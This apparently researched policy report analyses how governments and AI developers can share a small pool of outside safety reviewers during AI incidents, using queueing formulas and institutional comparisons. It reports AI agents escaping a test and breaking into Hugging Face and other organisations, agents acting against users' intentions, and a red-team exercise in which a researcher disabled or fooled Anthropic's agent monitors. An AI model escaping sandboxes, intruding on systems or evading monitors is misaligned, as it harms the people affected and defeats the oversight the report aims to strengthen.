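# Sharing scarce AI safety reviewers among governments and firms during incidents

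## Who reviews AI safety incidents and what they are asked to do

AI safety reviewers are specialists outside the companies that build advanced AI models. They examine a model, an incident or a company's safety practice and report what they find. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which come from a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An incident is an event that calls for urgent advice, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or acted against its developer's instructions. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

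After an event like that, the developer, its competitors and several governments may all want an outside opinion, and they tend to ask the same people. Those people are the pool, and each government or developer that asks them for a review is a client, whether or not it pays. Whether one small group can advise several clients in the same emergency, and still advise them well, depends a lot on what the clients want. One person can do some of the work in a few weeks, while other work keeps a team inside a company for months.

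### The kinds of review

Before a developer releases a model, it may let reviewers test what the model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or help an amateur make a biological weapon. The UK government's AI Security Institute sorts this work into three tiers by effort. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If those tests turn up something worrying, staff spend one to two weeks probing the model by hand. For large jumps in capability, they add full red-teaming, in which experts attack the model to find its weaknesses, and sometimes trials that compare people with and without the model's help. This tier takes several weeks. The institute described the tiers as an ideal, and it thought the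 science was too young for any outside tester to certify a system as safe.

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and they often share a single connection with a cap on use. On the institute's scale, a few days is enough for little more than the automated tier.

Some reviewers also doubt that a model is best reviewed just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that a capable model with bad aims would do its harm earlier, during training or internal tests. The break-in supports his argument, since it happened inside a test. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has come to a similar view. Its *Progress Report*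 (2026) called periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising, for risks from misaligned models, than assessment of a single model at launch. If they are right, demand will shift from the shortest reviews towards longer ones.

A developer may also write its own account of the risks its models pose and ask outsiders to check the argument. METR has done this checking for Anthropic several times. In METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, the review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report appears on May 8, and reviews of two sections of the August report appear on October 20 and November 5. A government that relied on the published reviews would have waited about two or three months for them, though the reviewers may have spent only part of that time on the work.

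Investigating an incident takes more of everything. METR set out in July 2026 what a thorough investigation should answer, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives a summary. Part of the work is to establish what happened:

- which models took part, and which safeguards were running
- how the agent's reasoning changed as events went on
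- whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies
- whether it would have gone further in other circumstances

Investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. They would need to run the models and reproduce the behaviour themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. METR would ideally add ablation tests, which involve removing part of the training data to see what difference it made.

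METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. A government in an emergency would probably get the narrower investigation first, but only the full one would assess whether the fix will work.

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months with some of the access that staff have. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software the company uses to monitor its own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher acted as a hostile model and, METR reported, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's private notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost at once. METR therefore concluded that current models, whose reasoning the monitors can read, would find it very hard to do the same. An evaluator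 outside the company probably could not have learned either that the monitors could be beaten or that current models would struggle to do it.

Later arrangements are much larger. In October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety research group, published the results of three weeks of similar work at OpenAI. The next month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi relays the terms for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and they get saved copies of models from different stages of training, relevant training data, records of the monitoring systems, and conversations with researchers.

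A reviewer-day is one reviewer working for one day. Assuming five-day weeks, METR's first stint at Anthropic took about 15 reviewer-days, the joint stint at OpenAI took about 30, and Apollo's will take a little over 500.

Advising a government on whether to act differs from the other tasks because it usually involves little new examination. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident on September 30, 2026, about a month after METR had published its own investigation. His advice drew on access already obtained for another purpose. Advice can also come quickly when access is in place. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis), reports that the UK institute obtained Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, and within a week published a warning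 that it could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. State bodies have an advantage in this work because they can draw on national security information that developers lack.

### The reviewing bodies

METR is probably the best-known reviewer, and it is small. It had around 35 employees in the summer of 2026, according to Business Standard, which cites an interview in Business Insider. In late November, METR's website listed 25 technical staff, seven people in operations, and a separate leadership and policy staff. The technical staff matter most for incidents because they are the ones who could investigate. Six METR researchers work inside Anthropic, and if all six are among those 25, one client has about a quarter of METR's potential investigators.

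Several other groups have narrower specialities than METR. Apollo Research, in London, concentrates on models that deceive or scheme. Redwood Research worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. The four assessors that signed with OpenAI in November were METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers analyse models' internal workings, which is a different skill from attacking a monitoring system or reading an incident log.

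Commercial evaluators are growing faster. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year and raised $40 million in August. But Vals AI tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, and its staff would need considerable retraining to explain why an agent broke out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test it. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, does work closer to incident review. Anthropic is embedding Faculty employees to test its safeguards and is paying for them directly. Because evaluators do such different work, a head count of the whole industry would overstate the number of people who could review any one emergency.

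More than a dozen countries have set up an AI safety institute or something similar, but that count may also overstate how many reviewers are available. The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and CEPA says governments, industry and researchers depend on the results. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in its Commerce Department and, since June 2026, a classified testing process. The European Union has its AI Office.

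The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members, but the published record does not show all of them running models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the network's three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute translated and labelled test data and later designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but no document shows it running a model. Adan and colleagues add that this does not prove Kenya could not have repeated the evaluation alone. Their example of a body that ran tests designed by others is the AI Office. Someone counting reviewers for an emergency would want to know who can run an evaluation from start to finish, and membership of the network does not show that.

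Governments and firms already commonly share reviewers. METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon). It partners with the UK institute, which also helps fund it, and has a contract to help the EU AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control. It belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and to a California task force on cybersecurity. Its most ambitious shared review was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. This let one team compare four competitors. The team documented 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions.

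That is good evidence that competitors will accept the same reviewers, but weaker evidence about emergencies, because METR planned the project in advance and the four companies did not all need an answer in the same week.

### Whether people or access is scarcer

If the pool is too small, the obvious remedy is to pay for a bigger one. METR's recent history suggests that this works slowly. In October 2024 a philanthropic initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND, and METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's own share at about $17 million. A year later the organisation was still looking for money: in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it said that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. Then in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six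 months. Its total contributions for 2024 had been $13.6 million. (Commitments can cover several years, so the two figures are not quite like for like.)

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that summer that the organisation lacked talent rather than money, even though it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article about the interview on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that Barnes ideally wanted a team many times larger. It adds that governments, companies and even religious groups had come to METR for help, and that there was far more work than its staff could do.

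Part of the difficulty is that METR wants one person to have many skills. Its job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* describes someone who can lead large projects from first idea to delivery, write reliable code, set a research agenda, and hire and develop other researchers. Such a person could presumably also get a job at an AI developer.

Barnes's account of the shortage may not be entirely right. METR told its donors in the first half of 2026 that it had hired excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes, so it can recruit, though more slowly than it would like. Some evaluators also lack donors like METR's. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the wider field's problem was partly money, because nobody had settled who would pay for the work. Evaluators also have expenses besides staff. The head of the evaluation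 company EquiStamp told Axios that for a harder cybersecurity test he would have to buy undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The older view was that lack of access limited safety reviews more than lack of staff. In 2024, in an online discussion of Anthropic's safety commitments, a commenter on METR's side conceded that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading developer. But the commenter thought the developers' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Commenting on a company's draft policy or placing one observer inside the company takes few people, so the commenter argued that a staff shortage could not explain why so little of this was happening. The commenter also expected that if a developer offered access and METR could not do the tests, both would say so publicly, and nobody would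 hold the missing tests against the developer.

This suggests, as a rough test, that access is scarcer than reviewers when available reviewers cannot get it, and that reviewers are scarcer when developers offer more access than reviewers can use.

By that standard the 2024 view was probably right for its time, and it still applies to testing before release. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios in July 2026 that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He attributed the short testing windows and the limits on use to that dependence, which hiring more testers would not remove. OpenAI's November agreements let assessors see a great deal, but thezvi judges that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

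For the deeper kinds of review, the events of 2026 favour Barnes's view. Four developers opened their internal models to METR in the spring, and by the autumn Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. The complaint then shifted to the number of reviewers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, one of several outsiders whose reactions appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell sells security services and was commenting from outside, so his view of how many reviewers are enough deserves little weight, and he gave no number. His reasoning is stronger. Reviewers with employee-level access also receive the volume of documents that employees produce, and a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with them while also trying to design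 its own tests.

The shortages of access and of reviewers are connected. If a developer caps testers' access to a model, they can use only a limited number of reviewer-days, even when more reviewers are free. Reviewing a developer that opens its files can take up hundreds of reviewer-days, during which those reviewers are unavailable to other clients.

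## Working out whether one pool can serve several clients

Whether a pool is large enough depends on how many requests it gets, how long each one takes and how often requests coincide. METR's work in the autumn of 2026 is probably the best evidence on this, though it is patchy.

### METR's commitments from August to November 2026

METR's list of its work gives most of the dates, and press reports give some staffing details. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all.

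METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), took much longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR researchers were placed at Anthropic.

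The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also mentions a METR probe into the year's hacking incidents by AI agents, but doesn't give the probe's dates or staffing. This may be the Hugging Face investigation, or a wider one that includes incidents at Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Work | METR staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26 | Report on the Hugging Face break-in | 2, plus 1 from another group | Mother Jones |
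| August 12 to October 29 | Study of Anthropic's research speed | about 2.5 full-time | Bot Mutiny |
| September 22 | Summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 before release | unknown | METR |
| September 30 | Written testimony to the US Senate | 1 named | METR |
| From October 15 | Placement inside Anthropic | 6 | CNA |
| October 20 | Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | unknown | METR |
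| October 22 | Results of three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring | 1, plus 1 from Redwood Research | METR |
| November 5 | Review of the automated research section of Anthropic's risk report | part of the research-speed study | METR |
| November 16 | Agreement on two assessments at OpenAI, one still without an agreed scope | unknown | thezvi |
| Unknown | Probe of hacking incidents by AI agents, possibly including Anthropic's | unknown | The Indian Express |

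METR did the November 5 review as part of the eleven-week study, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), so counting both would overstate the load. The study and the placement seem to be separate jobs. Scripps News reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said so, and that he said the study began well before the placement. If different people did the two jobs, METR had 8.5 people, about a third of its 25 technical staff, working on Anthropic in the second half of October.

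The jobs also differ a lot in size. Two and a half people working for eleven five-day weeks comes to about 140 reviewer-days. The Hugging Face team spent at most 18 reviewer-days on site, though it presumably did more analysis elsewhere.

Apart from the Senate testimony, every dated job concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in METR's risk report in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so Google and Meta may need METR again soon.

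The table lacks the number of people for about half the jobs and omits requests that METR turned down. The missing refusals matter more, because a pool that meets every request can look just as busy as one that turns away ten requests for each one it accepts, even though only the second is too small. Anyone who runs a pool should therefore record refusals from the first day.

### The calculation

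Telephone engineers in the early 20th century needed to know how many lines an exchange must have so that few callers find every line busy. The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published a formula for this in 1917. The formula can also apply to review teams, with teams in place of lines and incidents in place of calls.

The main input is the offered load, *a*, which is the average number of teams that would be busy if the pool met every request. It equals the number of incidents a year multiplied by the fraction of a year that each one occupies a team. If four clients each have two incidents a year, and each incident occupies a team for three months, then *a* = 8 × 0.25 = 2. For one client alone, *a* = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

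If the pool has *N* teams and clients cannot wait, the share of incidents that nobody reviews is:

B(N, a) = (a^N / N!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^N/N!)

Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. To derive the formula, let p(k) be the share of time during which exactly *k* teams are busy. Each new incident moves the pool from *k* busy teams to *k* + 1, and each finished review moves it back. Over a long period these moves must balance, which gives p(k + 1) = p(k) × a/(k + 1), so p(k) is proportional to a^k/k!. Dividing each of these terms by their sum from *k* = 0 to *N* gives p(k) itself. B(N, a) is p(N), the share of time during which all *N* teams are busy. Because incidents arrive at random, it is also the share of incidents that arrive when no team is free.

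For the four clients, the results are:

- With one team per client, each client has N = 1 and a = 0.5. The unreviewed share is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%.
- With four shared teams, N = 4 and a = 2. The unreviewed share is 0.667 ÷ 7, or 9.5%.
- With three shared teams, N = 3 and a = 2. The unreviewed share is 1.333 ÷ 6.333, or 21%.

Out of eight incidents a year, four separate teams miss about 2.7 on average, four shared teams miss 0.8, and three shared teams miss 1.7. Sharing helps because a client that relies only on its own team can't get an incident reviewed when that team is busy, even if the other three teams are idle. If they shared, the clients could give up a quarter of their reviewers and still get more incidents reviewed.

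The shared teams would still spend much of their time without an incident. Each team in a pool of four would be busy about 45% of the time, and each team in a pool of three about 53%. This spare time is why a team is usually free when an incident happens, though a funder may see it as waste. The pool can fill it with research or routine testing, provided that the staff can stop that work immediately.

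Real clients sometimes wait, and another of Erlang's formulas covers that case. It assumes that every client waits for the next free team, and that many reviews are short and a few are long. Under those assumptions, when each client has its own team, half of the incidents have to wait, and those wait six months on average. With four shared teams, 17% have to wait, for six weeks on average. Six weeks is still too long for a government that has to decide this week whether to act, so for urgent advice it seems reasonable to count a delayed review as a missed one.

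### What laws and the White House accord will add

Governments are adding predictable work for reviewers, such as annual audits, which should enter the calculation differently from incidents. A pool can schedule an audit for a quiet month, but a team that is committed to audits all year and cannot leave them is unavailable for incidents, which lowers *N*. If audits take up one of the four shared teams in the example, the unreviewed share rises from 9.5% to 21%, and if they take up two, it rises to 40%.

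The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has already produced work of this kind. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists its six signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as partly a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. If each signatory commissioned one assessment a year as large as Apollo's (six people for four months), the work would occupy 12 people full-time, or about half of METR's technical staff. Apollo's is only one of OpenAI's assessments, and thezvi reports that Transluce has a six-week engagement and intends to follow it with one of about eight weeks in early 2027.

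The European Union's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts would probably come from the same small field, and an evaluation after a serious incident could not be delayed until reviewers were less busy. Enforcement could therefore raise *a* as well as lower *N*.

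Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. These should be easier to plan for, since a pool has more than a year to hire and train people. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to disclose how they use outside assessors. It does not require audits, but it may increase demand for reviewers indirectly, because the state will hear about more incidents and may want outside advice on some of them. Strict rules on auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest might be worth having, but they would disqualify some people in a field that is already short of them.

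How much work an audit takes depends on how sure the client wants to be. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, proposed by AVERI, an auditing research body that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. If a law requires "an audit" without specifying a level, a pool can't tell whether to set aside two people for a fortnight or six people for four months.

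### When one event strikes every client

Erlang's formula holds only if incidents are independent, meaning that an incident at one client does not make one at another more likely. This is doubtful in AI because developers use similar methods, their models run on much of the same software, and a discovery at one company prompts others to look for the same problem.

In October 2026, flaws in shared software alarmed most of the world at once. Security researchers at OpenAI, Calif and Google-owned Wiz had used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. PHP's programmers released a fix on October 21, and by the next day governments and companies were taking sites offline while they installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). Authorities in the United States, the EU, Japan, China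 and Singapore issued urgent warnings.

Security agencies and software engineers handled this emergency, and there is no sign that governments competed for AI safety reviewers, though they might have. Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* reports that, according to Wiz's researchers, one person using frontier models had done in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months. Governments that read this would probably all have wanted to know, in the same week, which other models could find such flaws and how soon attackers would have them.

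The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case, because it did lead to requests for reviewers. ITPro describes a wave of admissions of similar misbehaviour afterwards, including the hacking of an Australian government website. The incidents may have been independent, but their disclosures were linked, and requests for review tend to follow disclosure. Promises can also make requests arrive close together. After Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to take in embedded evaluators, they announced arrangements involving METR within about a month of each other.

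In the example, sharing loses its advantage when a common-cause incident makes all four clients ask for a team on the same day, and separate teams then serve more clients. The four shared teams have been reviewing most of the ordinary incidents, so on average 2.2 of them are free when the emergency begins. Separate teams have been missing a third of the ordinary incidents and are idle more often, so on average 2.7 of them are free. Sharing also raises the chance that all four teams are busy at that point, from about 1% to 9.5%.

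The shared pool can still be better overall. Suppose one such emergency happens every year in addition to the eight ordinary incidents, and each client then needs a team for three months on average. Separate teams leave 43% of the year's requests unreviewed, and the shared pool leaves 29%. The shared pool reviews about 2.1 more ordinary incidents a year but serves about 0.4 fewer clients in the emergency. Separate teams would therefore be the better choice only if a review during the emergency were worth more than about five ordinary ones. That is possible, since an event that hits every client may well be the most dangerous of the year, but clients should have to make that case.

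The comparison above assumes that a busy team finishes its current review before responding to an emergency. If every team can drop ordinary work immediately, both arrangements have four teams for the emergency and the shared pool loses its disadvantage. A right to recall teams is therefore valuable to a shared pool, although using it harms the client whose review is interrupted.

The four clients may not need four teams. If four governments want to know what one model did, one investigation could answer them all, and a shared pool has at least one free team about 90% of the time. In the PHP case, most governments would have had much the same question. One investigation would help much less if four developers each needed someone to search their own systems for the same fault, because work at one company does little to clear the others. Whoever runs the pool should check early whether simultaneous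 requests can be met by the same investigation.

A pool may sometimes also get early warning. The researchers found the PHP flaws in late August, nearly two months before the public learned of them. A pool that had heard about them in confidence could have postponed routine work and kept teams free for late October.

### Specialists who cannot replace each other

The calculation so far assumes that any team can take any incident, but OpenAI's four assessors do different work. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Apollo and Goodfire are keeping to their usual specialities. It would therefore be wrong to count the four as interchangeable if an agent broke out of a sandbox.

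Suppose that two of the four shared teams can investigate only runaway agents, and the other two can investigate only biological risks. If each kind of incident makes up half the load, each pair of teams has a = 1, and 20% of incidents go unreviewed instead of 9.5%. Even more go unreviewed if demand is uneven. If three-quarters of the load concerns agents, the agent teams miss 31% of their incidents, while the biology teams miss 8% of theirs and are idle much of the time. Overall, 25% of incidents go unreviewed.

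A shortage of one rare skill can limit the pool even more. If every investigation needs someone who can analyse a model's training data, and the pool has only two such people, it can run only two investigations at a time, however many other staff it has. With the same load of 2, it would miss 40% of investigations.

The number of reviewers with the right skills may still exceed the number a client will let in. According to UA.News, METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers, while the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio and others do narrower reviews in the lowest. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. For an incident at a particular developer, *N* should therefore include only teams that have the skills and could get access within days.

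Training some people in a second speciality gives most of the benefit of training everyone. If one team in each pair learns to do both kinds of work in the pool split evenly between agents and biology, the unreviewed share falls from 20% to about 11%, close to the 9.5% of a pool where every team can do both. This assumes that a team with both skills can hand its case to a specialist team when one is free. A handover partway through an investigation loses some knowledge of the case, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller.

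### Using the method with uncertain numbers

Nobody yet knows how many AI incidents a year will need outside review, and the number depends heavily on what counts as an incident. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. This is one side's allegation, and few of the 80 would have needed a full investigation. Suppose they all fell within one year. If each had occupied one team for a week, OpenAI alone would have produced an offered load of about 1.5. If only two had needed a team, for three months each, the load would have been 0.5, the same as a client in the example.

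Three other cases give a little more evidence on how long reviews take. METR published its Hugging Face report about six weeks after the break-in, so that review took no longer than that. The study of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks, and Apollo's assessment will take four months. Only the Hugging Face review covered an incident, and METR thinks a full investigation takes longer, so three months seems a reasonable middle guess for a thorough incident review.

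These inputs are rough, so it is better to run the calculation for several loads than to look for one correct figure. The table below does this for four clients whose incidents each take three months.

| Incidents per client per year | Offered load | Unreviewed with one team per client | Unreviewed with four shared teams | Shared teams needed to miss under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 1.5% | 3 |
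| 2 | 2 | 33% | 9.5% | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 31% | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 67% | 57% | 11 |

Sharing is better at every load, so clients can decide to share before they have good data. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the load grows. At a load of 1, sharing nearly eliminates missed incidents, but at a load of 8 the four teams are almost always busy, and only more teams would help much. Larger pools are also more efficient. When the load doubles from 4 to 8, the number of teams needed rises only from seven to eleven.

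Planners who use the average load will underestimate the share of incidents missed. Suppose the load is equally likely to be 1 or 3. At the average load of 2, four teams miss 9.5% of incidents. But a load of 3 brings three times as many incidents as a load of 1, and four teams miss 21% of them. Across both possibilities, the teams can expect to miss 16% of incidents.

METR's staffing gives a rough idea of how large the present pool might be. Leaving out the six researchers at Anthropic, METR has about 19 technical staff, many of whom build tests or do research. If half of them had the right skills and could drop their other work, they would make about three teams of the size that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Three teams facing a load of 2 would miss 21% of incidents. But half is a weak guess. If only a quarter were available, they would make just one full team, which would miss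 two-thirds of incidents at the same load.

A year of records will improve these estimates only modestly. If a pool receives eight requests in its first year, the true average could plausibly be anything from about 3.5 to 16 a year. If each review takes a team three months, four teams would miss between 1% and 30% of incidents across that range. The pool can learn faster if, for every request, including those it refuses, it records the date, the skills needed, the people assigned, the days they worked and whether another client asked about the same event. How long reviews take and what mix of skills they need should become clear within about a dozen cases, even while the yearly number of incidents remains uncertain.

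## Choosing how to share reviewers

The calculations above assume that an available team can go to whichever client needs it. In practice, contracts and laws determine who may ask for a reviewer, who employs and pays that person, and who receives the report. Governments and developers have tried or proposed six main arrangements, and many clients use more than one.

### Separate agreements with one independent body

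Most reviewers already negotiate terms with each client. METR, for example, negotiates what it will examine, how long it will spend and what it may publish. The reviewing body employs the staff, but funding varies. METR relies mainly on donations, while Anthropic pays Faculty directly. The client normally sees the report first and can ask the reviewer to remove sensitive material before publication.

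These agreements need no new law, and they let one team compare competitors, as METR did in its spring risk report. But they don't guarantee that reviewers will be free for one client when another has an emergency, and they don't let a government examine an unwilling developer.

Negotiation can also be slow when both sides are willing. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It was already discussing an outside review with METR, which would get all the transcripts and some access to the models. About a month later, Anthropic still described the review as planned. Anthropic and METR may have been settling terms, or METR's investigators may have been busy with Hugging Face.

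### A standing panel for several governments

The European Union has a panel of experts, created by Article 68 of the AI Act, that all its member states can call on. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Article 69, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces as amended, lets member states use the experts for their own enforcement work and requires the Commission to help them get timely access.

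The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products obey the law, applies to the AI Office and explains why it needs help. The AI Office weighs the request against the panel's spare capacity and the need to keep experts available to every member state. It must decide within two weeks of having all the information it wants, and it must give reasons for a refusal. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two contributors, a team the same size as the one that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

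The experts keep their ordinary jobs, mostly at universities. The Commission pays them only when they work as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. Member states may have to pay fees for the advice, and in July 2026 the European Union tied those fees to the Commission's own rate. The panel's secretariat must send the advice to the authority that asked for it and publish it, unless publishing it would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

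Members of the European Commission's scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required applicants to declare their jobs, consulting, advisory posts and research funding from the past five years. As written, the ban covers an expert's own contracts but not those of the expert's employer. This matters because some panel members are already in the pool of reviewers. Marius Hobbhahn is a member, and his company, Apollo, signed its agreement with OpenAI in November. The Commission is supposed to catch such conflicts when it assigns people to a task. Miles Brundage of AVERI is also a member, so adding all 60 panel members to a count of the world's reviewers would count some people twice.

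A small state benefits greatly from the panel because access does not depend on bargaining power. But the panel is slow for an emergency. If a rapporteur needs documents from a developer, a third of the panel (20 people) must authorise the request, and the AI Office then has another two weeks to decide whether to pass it on. A national authority could wait four weeks before anyone asks the developer for anything.

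The panel's legal scope is probably a bigger obstacle. National authorities can use it only for their own enforcement of the Act, and only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office is also the sole supervisor of most systems that a developer builds on its own model. A national authority that suspects that such a system doesn't comply with the rules can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to answer. The panel is therefore likely to help the AI Office more than it helps individual states during incidents with frontier models.

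There is no sign yet that any member state has made a request to the European Commission's AI scientific panel. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated on November 5, 2026, lists a special meeting on October 9 about models that escaped control, but no national request. This is weak evidence that no state has made one, because the panel was only five months old and a pending or confidential request might not appear on the page.

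### Loans and joint tests among national institutes

An institute that lacks a particular skill could borrow someone from another country's institute. The obvious place to arrange this is the ten-member network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but it has concentrated on methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers the network's July meeting in Seoul and its first joint guidance, on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance and keeping logs. Neither this account nor the Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which covers an earlier meeting, describes a loan of staff or a joint investigation of an incident.

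Shared methods would help a borrowed evaluator fit into a new team quickly. They would help less with interviewing a developer's staff or reconstructing what an agent did.

Without a network procedure, two institutes would have to make their own agreement. The home institute would probably keep employing and paying the reviewer, while the host paid for travel and other costs. The host would receive the report, and the agreement would have to settle what the reviewer could tell their home government. No developer pays these borrowed officials, and many already hold a security clearance. But perhaps only a few institutes have people to lend, and in a common-cause incident the home government would want its staff back.

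The EU has a firmer legal basis for lending reviewers. Since July 2026 the AI Office has been able to appoint experts and whole investigative teams from national authorities for the systems it supervises, if those authorities agree. It must share what they find with the relevant national authorities, which gives a state some reason to lend its staff.

A small institute may not need to borrow a reviewer at first. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with few resources to work out which decision their results would inform, and then run light tests to see whether deeper work is worthwhile. A small institute could do this alone and ask for a specialist only if the tests showed a reason to look deeper.

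### A lead reviewer whose work others accept

When several governments have the same question about one model, they can let one of them answer it. Regulators have done this with medicines for decades. A company that wants to sell certain new medicines throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency, whose committee for human medicines includes a member from each state. The committee appoints one member as rapporteur and another as co-rapporteur, and each draws on a team at a national regulator. The rapporteur's team writes the main assessment. The co-rapporteur's team writes a second one or critiques the first, other members comment, and the committee adopts a single opinion. The European Commission then makes a decision that applies in every member state. The company pays the agency, which passes part of the fee to the regulators that did the work.

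This spares more than 20 regulators from repeating the assessment, and the co-rapporteur gives some protection against one team's mistake. A normal review takes up to 210 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. Reviews can go much faster. In 2020 the agency studied data on the first COVID-19 vaccine before the formal application arrived, and recommended approval about three weeks after receiving the application. The system also depends on its busiest members. The United Kingdom's regulator had led many reviews, so when the country left the EU, the agency had to find new lead reviewers for more than 370 medicines.

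Aviation accident investigation is closer to incident review. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The state where an accident happens must investigate it, but it can delegate all or part of the work to another state by agreement. Ukraine did this in 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over its territory. The Dutch Safety Board led the investigation because most of the passengers were Dutch.

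The investigating state employs and pays its own investigators. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who sees the evidence. These states also receive the draft report and have 60 days to comment. The investigating state must then either change the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comments. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, so other states don't have to wait a year or more for the basic facts.

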